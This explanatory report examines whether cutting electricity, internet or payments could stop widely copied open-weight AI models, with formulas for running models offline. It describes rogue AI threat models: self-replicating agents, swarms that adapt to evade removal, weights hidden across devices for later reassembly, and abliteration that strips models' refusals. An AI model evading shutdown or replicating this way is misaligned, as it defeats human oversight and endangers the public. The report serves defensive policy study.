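# Cutting electricity, internet access or payments to stop widely copied AI models

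## What a freely copied AI model still depends on

Cutting off infrastructure is one proposed way to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its developer can no longer switch off. A government or company would withdraw the electricity, internet connection or ability to pay that the software needs to run or act, rather than find and delete the software itself. The proposal matters most for models whose files anyone may download, since copies sit on computers all over the world and nobody keeps a list of them. Governments have cut networks, power and payments many times for other reasons, but almost all of those cases concern people. Applying their lessons to AI requires some idea of what a copied model needs.

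### Weights, inference and agents

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. During training, a program runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights takes about as much effort as copying any other file of the same size, and anyone with a copy has what that spending produced.

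Inference means running the finished model, for example when a computer uses the model's weights to turn a request for a travel plan into an itinerary. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of that computation, although the amount has risen with models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a dangerous model exists, measures against training become much less relevant and efforts to halt AI have to turn to inference.

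Some developers keep a model entirely to themselves. Many let the public use it through an app, or through an interface that accepts requests from customers' own programs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them. People often call such models "open source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) think this label overstates what most developers release, because the training data and much of the code usually stay private. Those missing parts matter to a scientist who wants to rebuild the model, but little to someone who only wants to use it.

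Publishing a model's weights does not determine where it runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over a network. A local model runs on hardware its user controls and can work without a network. Anthropic offers its Claude models only in hosted form. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so one person can use R1 through a company's servers while another runs it on a private machine. Closing the company's service would cut off only the first person.

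An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines over many steps. Developers build one by adding software to a model, known as scaffolding, which might give it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The agent plans, acts, takes in the result and acts again, with much less human help than a chatbot needs. Manus, a popular agent, can search the web, write software and buy things online. Nearly all of these actions go through a website or account that belongs to someone else, so outsiders can restrict an agent in ways they can't restrict a model that only answers questions on its owner's computer.

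### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that hosts a closed model controls the only copy its customers can access. It can see how customers use the model, fix it for everyone at once, close an account or shut down the service. Governments can also use that control, as when a US order took hosted models offline in June 2026.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, has released large open models itself, which gives the point some weight. They add that the developer cannot monitor how people deploy the weights, notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source. Anyone who later wants to switch off a copy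 must first find it, and the developer will usually know no more than anyone else about where it is.

The spread of a model is irreversible because each download is a complete copy from which others can be made. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can delete a model from their own pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual users, but a determined person can still get the file from somebody who saved it or posted it elsewhere.

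Platforms have not gone even that far. People can alter a model's weights to remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In November Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up plenty of similar ones. This is weak evidence about what a determined takedown could do, because Hugging Face does not seem to have attempted one. But even a thorough takedown would remove only Hugging Face's own copies, and some people are already preparing for one. The developer of Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, told NPR he was working to keep his tool available if the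 platforms turned against such models.

Licences do little to control how people use a model once its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a safer version, but it reaches only the users who choose to install it, and a malicious user would have no reason to. Weights stolen from a closed developer and shared would be just as hard to get back. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

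### What a running copy needs

A model stored on a disk can't produce anything until it runs on a computer with enough memory and a suitable processor, and it needs electricity for as long as it runs. The owner may have bought the computer years ago, leaving no seller or rental company to pressure. Hardware is a real obstacle to running the largest open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of malicious use of frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

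Other needs depend on how the model is used. It needs a network if the user and the computer are in different places, or if it works as an agent that has to reach websites, accounts or other agents. Money is needed if somebody rents the computer or the task involves buying something. A student using a model to summarise documents on a home computer needs neither a network connection nor a way to make payments.

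*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) names five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system that has escaped human control: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system would need all five to function globally, but that some of them would be enough to keep it going in one place or region. Robots and factories presumably matter only over years, as chips fail and need replacing. The list omits money, which seems an oversight for the nearer term, because an agent that rents its servers will lose them if it cannot pay.

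These losses also take effect at different speeds. Computation stops when the electricity does, unless there is a battery or a generator. Without a network, computation can continue, but its results stay on the machine. A block on payments may change nothing until the next bill is due. None of the three undoes what has already happened. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal and technical ways to halt AI agents, notes that cutting the power to a program's equipment does not reverse its external effects, such as emails sent and purchases made.

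### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is shared infrastructure whose few operators could deny it to many users. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how chokepoints form without anyone planning them. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where many others already are, because those connections are most useful. Over time, a few hubs acquire most of the links. Leaving a hub then becomes very hard, because a rival is of little use until many members move to it together.

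Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. The internet also came to depend on a few shared channels, although early enthusiasts thought no government could control it. Farrell and Newman report that roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

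A state can exploit this kind of hub only if there are just one or a few of them and users find them extremely difficult to bypass. The state also needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that allow it to act. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together. Farrell and Newman were writing about coercion between states, where a target that cannot find a substitute for months is in serious trouble.

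That timetable is shorter for software. According to *The Law of Stop*, whoever runs a server can shut it down, but the program can then start again on another one. Cutting off a server therefore works only if it happens before the program has moved, or if other providers refuse to host it. Speed is thus a condition for an effective chokepoint, along with a small number of operators and the lack of a substitute.

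Some of the things AI depends on are much more centralized than others. Card payments run through a few companies. Electricity reaches most buildings through one set of wires, and anybody without a generator, a battery or solar panels is unlikely to find a replacement within minutes. Computers are much less centralized, because many suppliers sell them without any shared network. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary goods of this kind from their theory, and a computer already in somebody's home depends even less on a hub.

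### Three cases

How much a cut achieves depends on who is running the model and where. Three situations cover most of the range.

In the simplest case, a person runs an open-weight model on a laptop. Once the files are on the laptop, the model needs no internet connection, and its developer cannot see the questions. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 can run the tools that remove a model's refusals. NPR found altered models being used for pornography and, according to a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room, for research into explosives. It also reported legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of attacks. In these cases the model only produces text or images, and the person carries out any further action, possibly after turning the laptop off.

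An agent on rented servers needs an account with a cloud company, a means of paying, a network connection and access to whatever services it acts through. This applies whether it works for an operator, such as a fraudster, or is a rogue AI, meaning a system acting outside the control of its developer and operator. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour building the capacity for a worldwide halt, suggest making several of these harder to get by requiring strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms such as Upwork. If the system stays inside data centres, they consider shutting it down fairly straightforward technically once somebody has traced it to the right machines.

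The hardest case is many coordinated copies on different machines, some in data centres and others on home computers, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" in which no single agent is very capable, but the whole is difficult to eradicate because the agents are everywhere, replicate themselves and adapt to evade removal. The copies need a network to coordinate, but no particular copy needs to survive, so losing one server, one account or one city's electricity leaves the rest running. Gruetzemacher also describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that reassembles it once the authorities relax their measures, but concedes that the reassembled system might be too slow. Barnett and colleagues say that finding every copy could be effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system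 that had spread this widely.

A common reply to worries about AI is that one can always pull the plug. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this assumes that somebody can recognise the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. The first assumption fails for the laptop user, whose activity nobody sees, and the second fails for the scattered copies. The third concerns the harm a shutdown would do to everyone else. Gruetzemacher roughly ranks the five dependencies by the damage that shutting them down would cause, with data centres lowest and electric power highest, and also expects that responders may be unable to tell which infrastructure the AI is using and may have to cut indiscriminately. Each possible cut therefore has to be judged by which of the three cases it would stop and by what the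 hospitals, shops and households on the same wires, networks and payment systems would lose.

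## Memory, speed and power needed to run a model offline

Someone with a model on a home computer can keep using it after internet access or payments are cut off. How useful it remains depends on how capable it is, how fast it answers and how long the owner can power the computer. A few short formulas give rough estimates for almost any model and machine.

While the network still works, the owner downloads the model's weights and a free program to run them, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, and saves both to a disk. When the owner types a request, the program loads the weights into the computer's fast memory and splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The processor works through all the request's tokens together, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model.

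### Fitting a model into memory

Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. The space they take up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters occupies 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, combines a graphics processor (GPU) with 32 GB of fast memory.

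Quantization reduces the memory needed by rounding the weights to a coarser scale. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. The program stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights so that the 16 values cover that group's range. The 27 billion parameters then fit in 13.5 GB, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, so people who prepare quantized files often keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision, which makes real files larger than the formula predicts. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* (2026), a mostly 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model that a user posted on Nvidia's forum, takes up 20.8 GB.

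The computer also needs working space. The program stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for this cache with a text of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for other overheads. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40 billion. Epoch AI noted that a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning could need about 16 GB for the cache alone.

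Newer models seem to use memory more efficiently. Hessling, an independent tester, ran a 27-billion-parameter model at about 5 bits per parameter on one RTX 5090, with room for 65,536 tokens of context. The model file was 19 GB, and total memory use was only 22.1 GB. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) calls 24 GB workable and 32 GB comfortable for Qwen 3.8 27B, which came out in August 2026. The old RTX 3090 has 24 GB, so running the model doesn't require a recent card.

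### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

To produce a token, the processor has to read the weights out of memory. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading when a computer serves only one person, so the rate at which data leaves the memory, called bandwidth, sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A computer that reads 13.5 GB from memory for each token, at 1,000 GB per second, can generate at most about 74 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) confirms that memory bandwidth limits generation speed. Generation was 1.6 times as fast on a desktop computer with a bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second as on one with 819.

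Actual speeds are often well below the limit. Hessling's card has a bandwidth of roughly 1,800 GB per second, which would allow about 94 tokens per second with a 19 GB file, but he averaged 55. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* warns that actual performance can differ greatly from the specifications on paper.

Some software gets around the limit by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the full model check them in one pass, so a single reading of the weights can yield more than one token. *Inference & Performance* (2026) reports 286 tokens per second for a 27-billion-parameter model on two RTX 5090s. That is slightly more than the formula allows for a 4-bit file on those cards, so drafting probably contributed to the speed.

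A larger saving comes from the model's design. In a dense model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory, but the processor reads only the ones the router picked. The memory needed therefore depends on the total number of weights, while speed depends on the number used for each token.

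Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, for example, has 180 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. Its weights need about 110 GB at 4.89 bits each, according to *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* on RigBase, a site that collects measurements from home computers. The model reads about a thirtieth of that data for each token, whereas a dense model of the same size would have to read all of it. RigBase lists a speed of 68.8 tokens per second on a small desktop machine with 128 GB of memory.

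The newest small models run well on old cards. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, published a day after that model's release in December 2026, reports 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 and 34 on an RTX 3060 with only 12 GB of memory. The model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It also has an 11.5 GB lookup table, not included in the parameter count in its name, which can be stored in ordinary memory or on a disk. The formula would allow more than 600 tokens per second on a card of the 3090's class, so other delays limit the speed when there is little data to read.

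### Energy per token, and what a solar panel can supply

A watt is one joule per second, so the energy for each token is:

joules per token = power in watts ÷ tokens per second

If the computer in the first example draws 350 watts while it produces 74 tokens per second, each token takes about 4.7 joules. A 400-watt solar panel that gets five hours of full sun a day would yield 2 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 million joules. That is enough for about 1.5 million tokens a day, or about 1,500 long answers of 1,000 tokens each. The computer would need less than six hours to write them.

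Most of the energy used in the calculation itself goes on moving weights. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating energy use on the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. Its figures are 11.68 trillionths of a joule for each bit that leaves the memory and 0.52 trillionths for each arithmetic operation, with six operations per parameter per token. At those rates, a model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would use about 1.3 joules to read the weights once and less than 0.1 joules on the arithmetic for one token. Quantization therefore saves energy as well as space. Serving many people at once also takes much less energy per person, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them.

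The table applies the formulas to other machines, with every model stored at exactly 4 bits per parameter. The bandwidth and power figures for the phone and the laptop are round numbers assumed for expensive recent devices. For the Mac Studio, a desktop computer with Apple's M5 Ultra chip, the table uses Apple's reported figures of 1,200 GB per second and roughly 300 watts at peak.

| Machine and bandwidth | Model | Weights | Read per token | Maximum speed | Power | Energy per token | Tokens from 2 kWh |
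|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 70 GB/s | 4 billion, dense | 2 GB | 2 GB | 35 per second | 5 W | 0.14 J | 50 million |
| Laptop, 400 GB/s | 27 billion, dense | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 30 per second | 60 W | 2.0 J | 3.6 million |
| Gaming computer, 1,000 GB/s | 27 billion, dense | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 74 per second | 350 W | 4.7 J | 1.5 million |
| Mac Studio, 1,200 GB/s | 27 billion, dense | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 89 per second | 300 W | 3.4 J | 2.1 million |
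| Four Mac Studios, 4,800 GB/s together | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 92 per second | 1,200 W | 13 J | 550,000 |

Running day and night at 35 tokens per second, the phone would produce about 3 million tokens a day and use 0.12 kilowatt-hours, a small part of what the panel supplies. A real phone would probably slow down as it heated up, but electricity is hardly an obstacle. The laptop could also run around the clock on the panel if it had a battery for the night.

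Laptop chips also perform well. RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* lists measured speeds of 59.5 to 74.5 tokens per second for Inkling 2 Mini, a 4-bit model, in about 20 GB of memory. Longer documents delay the answer more, because the chip has to process all of the text before it starts answering. RigBase estimates a delay of 9.5 seconds for 8,000 tokens.

### Running the largest open models

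Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, is far too large for any of these single machines. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, gives about 104 billion active parameters for the base model from which Moonshot AI developed it. At 4 bits the weights fit on a 2 TB portable drive, so a copy is easy to store or hide, but running the model is difficult because it takes 1,400 GB of fast memory.

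Apple's experiment with a smaller model, Muse Spark Open, gives an idea of what a determined owner could do. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives 408 GB, but the real file needs about 493 GB. With working space added, that is too much for one Mac Studio with 512 GB. Apple spread the model over four of them and got just over 36 tokens per second. In theory, four machines reading their shares at the same time should manage about 190. Much of the loss presumably comes from the machines exchanging intermediate results over cables for every token.

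If four Mac Studios ran Kimi K3.1 Pro with the same losses, they would produce about 18 tokens per second and use some 65 joules per token. The solar panel could then power only about 110,000 tokens a day, enough for more than a hundred ordinary answers but only five or so that involve 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $12,300 for a Mac Studio with half the necessary memory, and buyers of the 512 GB version were waiting 13 to 15 weeks in November 2026. A company or a criminal group could afford four of these computers, but most households could not.

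Software can reduce the memory a model needs by running it more slowly. gavamedia's *deltafin* is a free program that runs Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro and about the same size, on a single Mac. It downloads experts as the model calls for them and keeps them on the disk, so it needs a network connection until the disk holds all of them. After that, the disk's speed limits the model's speed. A fast disk delivers perhaps 7 GB per second, so reading the 52 GB needed for each token takes more than seven seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two hours. The wait would be shorter if some of the experts were already in memory. This is still only practical for getting an occasional answer from a very large model, and it would be useless for an agent that has to take many steps.

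### Energy use on one consumer card

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, measured the energy use of 18 small open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. They wrote 15 prompts, from "What is the capital of France?" to requests for a program with tests, and gave each one to every model three times. They recorded the card's power draw twice a second. To calculate the energy used per token, they multiplied average power by the time each answer took, then divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

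The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, used 0.27 joules per token and produced 329 tokens per second. The least efficient, with 7 billion, used 2.48 joules per token and produced 57.5 tokens per second. Size was an imperfect guide to energy use, as one model with 3.8 billion parameters used about a fifth more energy per token than two with 3 billion. Dividing average power by speed gives a reasonably good estimate of energy per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate is 2.1 joules. The gap between that and 2.48 mostly comes from the time spent on the prompt, which the speed figure leaves out.

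Reasoning raised the energy used per answer much more than the energy used per token. Some of the models can write out intermediate steps before they reply, and users can switch this on or off. With reasoning on, a model of 0.8 billion parameters used 2,244 joules per prompt instead of 319, mainly because it wrote about seven times as much. Its energy per token rose only from 0.62 to 0.64 joules. Vartziotis and colleagues expect energy per token to rise too when outputs are long, because the processor rereads a growing cache for each new token. The answers in this test were probably too short to show that effect, averaging roughly 3,500 tokens for the model with the longest answers.

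These measurements cover only the graphics card. A solar panel must also power the processor and screen and make up for losses in the power supply. Zähl and colleagues found that the card drew between 12 and 26 watts when idle with a model loaded. They take 100 answers of 300 tokens as a typical day's use of a home assistant. Generating those answers with the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, while leaving the card idle at 20 watts for a day uses nearly half a kilowatt-hour. An owner short of electricity would save far more by turning the computer off between questions than by choosing a more efficient model.

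### How far local models trail the best

Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis also estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card lagged the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. The lag is the number of months between trend lines drawn through each group's scores over time. It was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

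Epoch AI also gave reasons to think the true lag is longer. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and the largest models in the comparison would not fit on the card with a long chain of reasoning. However, Epoch AI left out models that keep part of their weights outside the card's memory because it said they run slowly, and this could make the lag look longer than it is. InsiderLLM's figure of 34 tokens per second on a 12 GB card suggests that speed is less of a problem for these models now.

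Most later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those that need a rack of expensive hardware. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the companies making closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

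The lag varies a lot around this average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyberattack skills and about 7 months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a user would notice on an unusual task.

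How far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading closed models depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported at its launch that it scored 55 on one widely used index, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only one, at 58. The Korean summary also puts it about level with a leading closed model on a test of command-line work, at 65.7 percent against 66.4. But it scored 39.4 against 65.8 on very hard academic questions without tools, and 31.5 against 65.0 on rebuilding whole programs.

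Epoch AI's estimate that models able to run on a single gaming card are 6 to 12 months behind the best models still looks like a reasonable guess at the end of 2026. The largest open models were about three months behind in October 2025 and are three or four months behind now, so there is no sign that open models in general have caught up or fallen back much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 6 months behind would manage tasks a little under half as long as the best models can, and a model 12 months behind would manage tasks less than a quarter as long.

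Such a model can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyberattack skills, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, but the model's score on the company's own test of writing such attacks fell only from 90.5 to 81.0 percent.

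### What a model loses offline

Without a connection, a model can't search the web for today's prices, a new law or the state of the roads, and its weights reflect only text from before its training ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weak result on academic questions without tools suggests that this limits open models more than closed ones. An owner can save an encyclopedia, manuals or medical references to the disk in advance for the program to search. For narrow tasks, the weights may be enough. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal.

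An owner who stays offline also misses new models and software fixes, and falls further behind the best model for as long as the cut lasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because its weights stayed the same and no better open model had appeared. A shutdown of a few days makes no practical difference, but after a year the owner's model would be one and a half to two years behind the best, if development continued elsewhere at the same pace.

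An offline agent can still use the tools on its own machine to write and run programs, edit files and control equipment connected by cable. It cannot reach email, online shops, bank accounts or other people's computers.

The loss of parallel copies may matter most for large-scale misuse. A computer that handles several conversations together reads the model's weights once for all of them, so its total output rises with each added conversation until arithmetic or cache memory becomes the limit. Home machines reach that limit early. The pair of RTX 5090s in *Inference & Performance* produced 692 tokens per second over four conversations, about two and a half times their output with one conversation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured 6,053 tokens per second for each H100 with a much larger model of 397 billion parameters, while each user still received 71 tokens per second. That is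 about 85 conversations per chip, so a thousand chips could serve 85,000. A fraudster with a gaming computer and no network can run a handful of assistants at most, and cannot use them to reach victims.

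## Stopping an AI's actions and stopping its computation

Whether a cut works depends on whether it is meant to stop an AI's actions or its computation. A network cut stops a fraudster's AI assistants from acting, but they go on computing. If an agent schedules a bank transfer for Friday and a power cut stops its computation on Thursday, the bank will still send the money.

### Five things a cut might stop

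An AI system computes when a processor runs its weights to produce tokens. It communicates with users, websites or other copies. It acts on the world when it makes a payment, changes a file on someone else's server or moves a robot arm. It may also acquire resources, such as money, accounts and more computers, or copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it sets up a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, its code and the software they need.

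It is uncertain how well current AI models can replicate autonomously. In controlled tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models copied themselves to other machines, and each copy then ran with no external dependencies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rated autonomous replication as speculative. That rating rests on two earlier studies with conflicting results, so the newer tests are better evidence that models can replicate autonomously, though not that they would succeed against well-defended machines.

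The five activities overlap. For example, renting a server is an action that needs communication and provides a resource. But the activities depend on different infrastructure. The table assumes that each cut affects every machine the AI is using. In the table, "network" means the wider internet.

| Activity | Power lost | Network lost | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Stops when batteries and generators run out | Continues | Continues on owned machines, and on rented ones until the provider closes the account |
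| Communicating | Stops | Stops beyond the local network | Continues until an unpaid connection lapses |
| Acting on the world | Stops, except for orders already placed with others and people who already have an answer | Stops through online accounts, continues through people and local machinery | Purchases stop, free services remain |
| Acquiring resources | Stops | Stops online, continues through people on the spot | Buying and renting stop, gifts and theft continue |
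| Copying itself | Stops, but stored copies survive | Stops between sites, continues within a building or by portable drive | Stops on newly rented machines, continues on owned or hijacked ones |

### The three cuts in practice

Only a power cut stops computation directly, and even then a laptop can keep running on its battery. A large laptop battery holds about 100 watt-hours. A laptop that draws 60 watts while running a 27-billion-parameter model would last 100 minutes on that battery and could generate about 180,000 tokens.

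Cutting power to a data centre stops all five activities of an agent on rented servers there, except those it has already instructed other companies to carry out, such as the bank transfer. The activities resume if the agent's operator restarts it elsewhere from saved files. Copies spread across many sites are even harder to stop this way, because those that still have power can later replace those that lost it.

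After a network cut, an AI agent on a rented server can keep computing, but it can no longer reach its online accounts, rent a second server or send its weights anywhere. Its operator also cannot give it new orders.

Cutting an AI's network connection may stop its actions only temporarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI's access to the world, such as an internet connection, from its permissions, such as authority to make payments or open accounts. A network cut removes the access but not the permissions. When the connection returns, the AI's passwords will still work, and a program that queues undelivered messages will send them. Closing the AI's accounts removes the permissions without taking everyone else offline.

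A network cut does little to stop someone who runs a model on their own computer and acts on its answers. It would delay an email fraud, but the person could still use the model's answers to rob a neighbour. They could also copy the weights to a portable drive and give it to a friend, so the model can still spread.

When the internet fails, many copies that were working together can no longer coordinate. Copies in one building can still exchange messages over its local network, but a copy on a home computer has only the last instructions it received. It can't spread to distant machines, though it could still damage the one it is on, for instance by encrypting the owner's files.

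Cutting payments does not affect a model running on its owner's laptop. It stops an agent's purchases immediately, but the agent's rented servers keep running until a bill goes unpaid. Copies on hijacked home computers hardly depend on payments, because the computers' owners pay for the electricity and internet connection.

### Agents on local networks and machinery

A factory, warehouse or water plant has its own local network. An agent on a computer inside the building can send commands to pumps, vehicles or robot arms without an outside connection, so cutting internet access doesn't remove its most direct way of acting. A power cut stops the computer and most of the machinery, but not vehicles and drones that run on batteries.

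The people responsible for an industrial plant may depend on its outside connection more than an AI agent running inside it does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a broken path between a controller and the process it controls as one way control can fail. An engineer who normally stops the pumps from an office across town could lose that ability in a network cut, while the agent keeps its own connection to them. The paper also lists stop commands that work only if the program cooperates, and interruptions that leave a system in a corrupted state halfway through an operation. Cutting the power needs no cooperation from the program, but it may well interrupt a chemical process or a moving robot at a bad moment.

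Gruetzemacher suggests that robHardware should require a new cryptographic authorisation at regular intervals to keep a robot running. Only infrastructure under human control could issue these authorisations, and no software could override the requirement. If the robots received them over the internet, a network cut would stop the robots as soon as their last authorisation expired. Harmless robots would stop too, and existing robots would probably need new hardware to use this safeguard.

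### Containment, eradication and the restart problem

Containment stops an AI from spreading or acting, while eradication removes every working copy. None of the cuts in the table eradicates an AI. A power cut empties a computer's fast memory, which ends whatever the model was writing, but the weights remain on a disk that keeps its contents without electricity.

When the power returns, the computer can load the weights again, and many servers restart their programs automatically. A disk that delivers 7 GB per second can load the 13.5 GB of a 27-billion-parameter model in about two seconds, and the 1,400 GB of Kimi K3.1 Pro in a little over three minutes. Agents often save notes on their progress to files, so a restarted agent may resume its task near where it stopped.

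Gruetzemacher argues that if containment is relaxed before anyone has dealt with the AI, the situation returns roughly to what it was before the cut. A temporary cut gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

Accidents are a partial exception. Many agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that people can't control their interactions, even though none of the agents is trying to escape control. Breaking the connections between them may end the episode, and disabling whatever coordinated them may prevent another. Gruetzemacher compares such cuts to the rules that halt stock trading after a steep fall, which are automatic and easy to reverse. But if an AI is resisting control, he would keep each measure in place until responders had verified that the threat was gone.

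Responders can sometimes realistically eradicate a particular rogue agent, but not the popular open-weight model it runs on. The agent consists of the model's weights together with its instructions, saved notes and passwords. Finding and erasing every copy of that combination would get rid of the agent, even if the same weights were doing harmless work on thousands of other computers. However, nobody can recall all the copies of the weights, so a malicious user can always start another agent.

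### What defenders must do in the time bought

Responders would have to find the affected machines, erase or remove their disks, cancel the agent's passwords and fix the weaknesses it used to get in. Otherwise, a copy they missed could get back in the same way. Gruetzemacher also proposes that computers restart in a safe mode so that operators can check them before normal work resumes.

Deciding what to do would take some of the time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played a committee of senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and discuss possible responses before recommending one to the president.

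Much of the repair work needs the infrastructure that the cut removes. Technicians manage servers remotely, software fixes arrive over the internet, and erasing a disk takes electricity unless somebody pulls it out of the machine. Vermeer (2025) notes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that a global internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to coordinate its eradication without the internet. Disconnected machines are also harder to trace because they send out no traffic that could reveal them, so responders would want to record that traffic before they cut the connection.

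As a compromise, Gruetzemacher considers restoring the power but leaving the networks off. Any surviving copies could compute again, but only in isolation, and staff could examine the machines one by one. This would be feasible in a data centre with people on site, but inspecting millions of home computers would require help from their owners, most of whom would not know what to look for.

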